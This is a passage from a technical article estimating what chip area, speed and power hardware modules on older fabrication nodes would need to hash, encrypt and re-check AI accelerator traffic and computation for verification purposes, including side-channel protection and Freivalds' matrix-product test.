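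The module does not need to keep the data after hashing it, because the host stores the originals. It also doesn't need a processor to move the data, the step that slowed OpenTitan down. When Ciani and colleagues gave OpenTitan a better data path, its engines reached their full rated speed on data already inside the secure part of the chip. In Cankaya's proposal, the taps have fixed circuits, run no software, and leave the computers that later check the records to reassemble files and messages. He would build the taps from FPGAs, chips whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. He considers hashing at full line speed mostly solved as a research problem, though he knows of no commercial product that does it.

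### Getting the data onto the chip

At 200 MHz and one bit per cycle, an 800 Gb/s stream would need 4,000 input pins. Satoh mentions a similar drawback of his design, in which each additional AES engine needs 256 more data lines. Chips with fast links therefore use transceivers, circuits that send or receive a serial stream at many times the chip's clock rate.

Transceiver speed depends on the node far more than hashing speed does. The 130 nm programmable chips of the early 2000s typically had transceivers that ran at about 3 Gb/s, and those on the fastest 40 nm models reached about 11 Gb/s. An 800 Gb/s link would need about 260 of the 130 nm transceivers or 70 of the 40 nm ones. Today's 800 Gb/s links use eight lanes at over 100 Gb/s each, and each pulse carries two bits as one of four levels of brightness or voltage. A mature-node transceiver can't read such a signal.

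A converter chip made on a newer node could split the eight fast lanes into many slow ones. Cankaya notes that the receivers in a network tap need a sophisticated signal processor to turn light into bits, and that securing the supply chain for such a processor takes years, even for one country's own use. A host that controlled the converter could also pass the module a false copy of the traffic. A state with only old factories would therefore find the converter the hardest part of an 800 Gb/s module to make itself.

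Most modules might not need that speed. Cankaya would draw the boundary around a group of a few hundred accelerators and tap only the link that carries users' requests and the answers. The much faster links between the accelerators would stay inside the boundary. Suppose 300 accelerators each produce 5,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second, which is a lot for a large model, and that each token travels in a 300-byte message:

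300 × 5,000 × 300 bytes = 450 megabytes a second = 3.6 Gb/s

Three SHA-256 cores could hash the traffic from users. Other traffic, such as file transfers and maintenance, uses the same link. Cankaya's cost estimate assumes that the total is at most a hundred times the traffic from users, which in this example would be 360 Gb/s and require 225 cores. He adds that the actual mix of traffic is still unknown.

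A module that can't authenticate all the traffic can check a random sample instead, a fallback that Petrie and Aarne suggest. If the module hashes one packet in ten and the host can't predict which, a host that falsifies 100 packets has a 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003 per cent, chance of escaping detection. The module then needs only a tenth as many cores, but its receivers still have to take in every packet before it can choose which to hash.

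Training is the hardest case because the accelerators constantly exchange results over their fastest links. Cankaya expects taps on these links would have to sample the light before any receiver reads it. A few receivers could then serve many fibres, but each receiver would still need to read the signal at full speed. The engineering firm Amodo Design is studying whether taps can split the light at these speeds under realistic conditions.

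### Encryption needs protection that hashing does not

The hash cores need no masking, but some modules would also have to encrypt, and every encryption engine holds a key. Petrie and Aarne propose an "interlock", a device that encrypts all the data passing through it to or from an accelerator, so that only approved accelerators can read it. Since AES in counter mode encrypts a counter, the interlock can encrypt the counter values in advance and add almost no delay.

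The closer the interlock sits to the accelerator, the more data it has to handle. Petrie and Aarne estimate what share of an Nvidia H100's computing power the encryption would use if the accelerator did it itself, at about 75 operations per byte. The last three columns of the table give the equivalent in pipelined AES engines at 200 MHz.

| Data path on an H100 | Gigabytes per second | Share of computing power | AES engines | Area at 130 nm | Area at 40 nm |
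|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the rest of the server (PCIe) | 128 | 0.5% | 40 | 29 mm² | 4 mm² |
| Link to other accelerators (NVLink) | 900 | 3% | 282 | 203 mm² | 28 mm² |
| Main memory | about 3,000 | 11% | 938 | 675 mm² | 95 mm² |

The areas are for engines without protection against side-channel attacks. Hwang and colleagues measured the overhead of one kind of protection by putting two versions of the same circuit on a 180 nm chip. One version uses ordinary gates. In the other, every gate has a partner that computes the opposite value, and both return to zero in each cycle, so one gate of each pair switches in every cycle, whatever the data. The team also ran the wires of each pair side by side to match their electrical load, because a difference would still show up in the power consumption.

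An attack on the ordinary copy found the whole 128-bit key after 8,000 encryptions. On the protected copy, it found 11 of the 16 key bytes after 1.5 million encryptions, leaving about 1.1 trillion possible keys, which a computer can search. But the attack relied on a signal marking the start of each encryption, which a real attacker would not have.

The protected copy took three times the area and about four times the power, and ran at a quarter of the speed, so it needs about 12 times the area for the same throughput. The 32 engines for an 800 Gb/s link would grow from 23 to about 280 square millimetres at 130 nm, and from 3 to about 40 square millimetres at 40 nm.

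Masking can require even more chip area. OpenTitan's masked engine takes 72 cycles per block, so at 200 MHz it encrypts about 0.36 Gb/s, and the link would need 2,250 copies. At 100,000 gate equivalents each, they would cover 1,125 square millimetres at 130 nm, which is more than fits on one chip, and 158 square millimetres at 40 nm. A masked pipeline would be more efficient than thousands of small engines, but protected encryption is still the task where the choice between 130 and 40 nm matters most.

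A fast link also gives the attacker far more to measure. At 800 Gb/s the module encrypts 6.25 billion blocks a second, so it would reach the 1.5 million encryptions of Hwang's test in about a quarter of a millisecond. The attacker would learn much less from each encryption, because dozens of engines running at once disturb the measurement. Even so, changing the encryption key once a day, like the signing key, would be far too slow, and the module would probably also need a filtered power supply inside a protective enclosure.

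At 50 MHz the ordinary AES engine drew 54 milliwatts and the protected one 200. Scaled to 130 nm and 800 Gb/s, they would draw about 24 and 88 watts. Petrie and Aarne put the heat from a Blackwell accelerator, the generation after the H100, at up to 1,200 watts, so encryption would add about 2 or 7 per cent to that. Intel's 45 nm engine used less than a tenth of the energy per bit assumed in the 24-watt estimate, so a better design could use much less power.

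### Re-running AI work

Petrie and Aarne would like the module to double-check the work of one of the 192 identical processing units in a Blackwell chip. The whole chip performs about 4.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, so one unit performs about 23 trillion.

Basilisk falls short of this by a factor of more than 20,000, even if one assumes 16 operations in every cycle. Its memory connection is just as limiting. A model with 100 gigabytes of parameters has to read all of them for each step of its answer, unless its design lets it skip some. Basilisk reads 124 megabytes a second:

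100,000 megabytes / 124 megabytes per second ≈ 806 seconds

So a single token would take more than 13 minutes. Basilisk is a small general-purpose processor, and its designers wanted to show what open tools can do. It is evidence that a state can make a trustworthy control processor at 130 nm, but we can infer little from it about the fastest AI chip possible at that node.

Google's first TPU, an AI accelerator it began using in 2015, is a better guide. It had 65,536 small multipliers on a 28 nm chip of at most 331 square millimetres. At 200 MHz, performing 23 trillion operations a second takes about 58,600 multipliers, so the module would need roughly as many as the TPU. With ideal scaling, the TPU's design would cover up to 675 square millimetres at 40 nm and about 7,100 at 130 nm. Lithography machines can print chips of up to about 850 square millimetres. A 40 nm version could therefore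 conceivably fit on one very large chip, but a 130 nm version would have to be spread over eight or nine.

Both sides could avoid this with Cankaya's proposal, in which a small trusted chip gives the computation to an ordinary accelerator that nobody has to trust. The trusted chip passes on the recorded inputs but withholds the claimed result, then compares the accelerator's answer with the claim. An accelerator that secretly favoured the host could not fake a match, because it would not know the claimed result. The trusted chip only has to manage data and compare bits, which is well within reach at 130 nm. This arrangement would sit in the guarded computers that check samples, like the small trusted clusters that Baker and colleagues propose, and not in the module on the cable.

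Mathematics offers another shortcut. Most of the work in a large AI model is matrix multiplication, and checking a product is much cheaper than computing it. To check whether A × B = C, the checker picks a random list of numbers r and tests whether

A × (B × r) = C × r

Rūsiņš Freivalds showed in the 1970s that a wrong product C almost always fails the test. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes 68.7 billion small multiplications and the check takes 50 million, about 1,400 times fewer. A module that checked 1/192 of a Blackwell's work this way would need about 43 multipliers instead of 58,600, although each would have to handle larger numbers. It would also have to read up to 8.6 gigabytes of matrices a second, so the memory connection would again be harder to build than the arithmetic circuits.

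The saving depends on processing many tokens at once. That is possible when checking a recorded answer, because all its tokens are already known, but not while a model is producing them one at a time.

Rounding complicates both re-running and Freivalds' test. Accelerators round their numbers, and the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, so two chips that run the same computation correctly can differ in the last digits. Cankaya cites Verde, a system that fixes the order of operations and gets identical bits from different Nvidia GPU models. Freivalds' test adds the numbers in a different order from the accelerator, so it would have to tolerate small differences, and a host might use that tolerance to hide a slightly altered computation.
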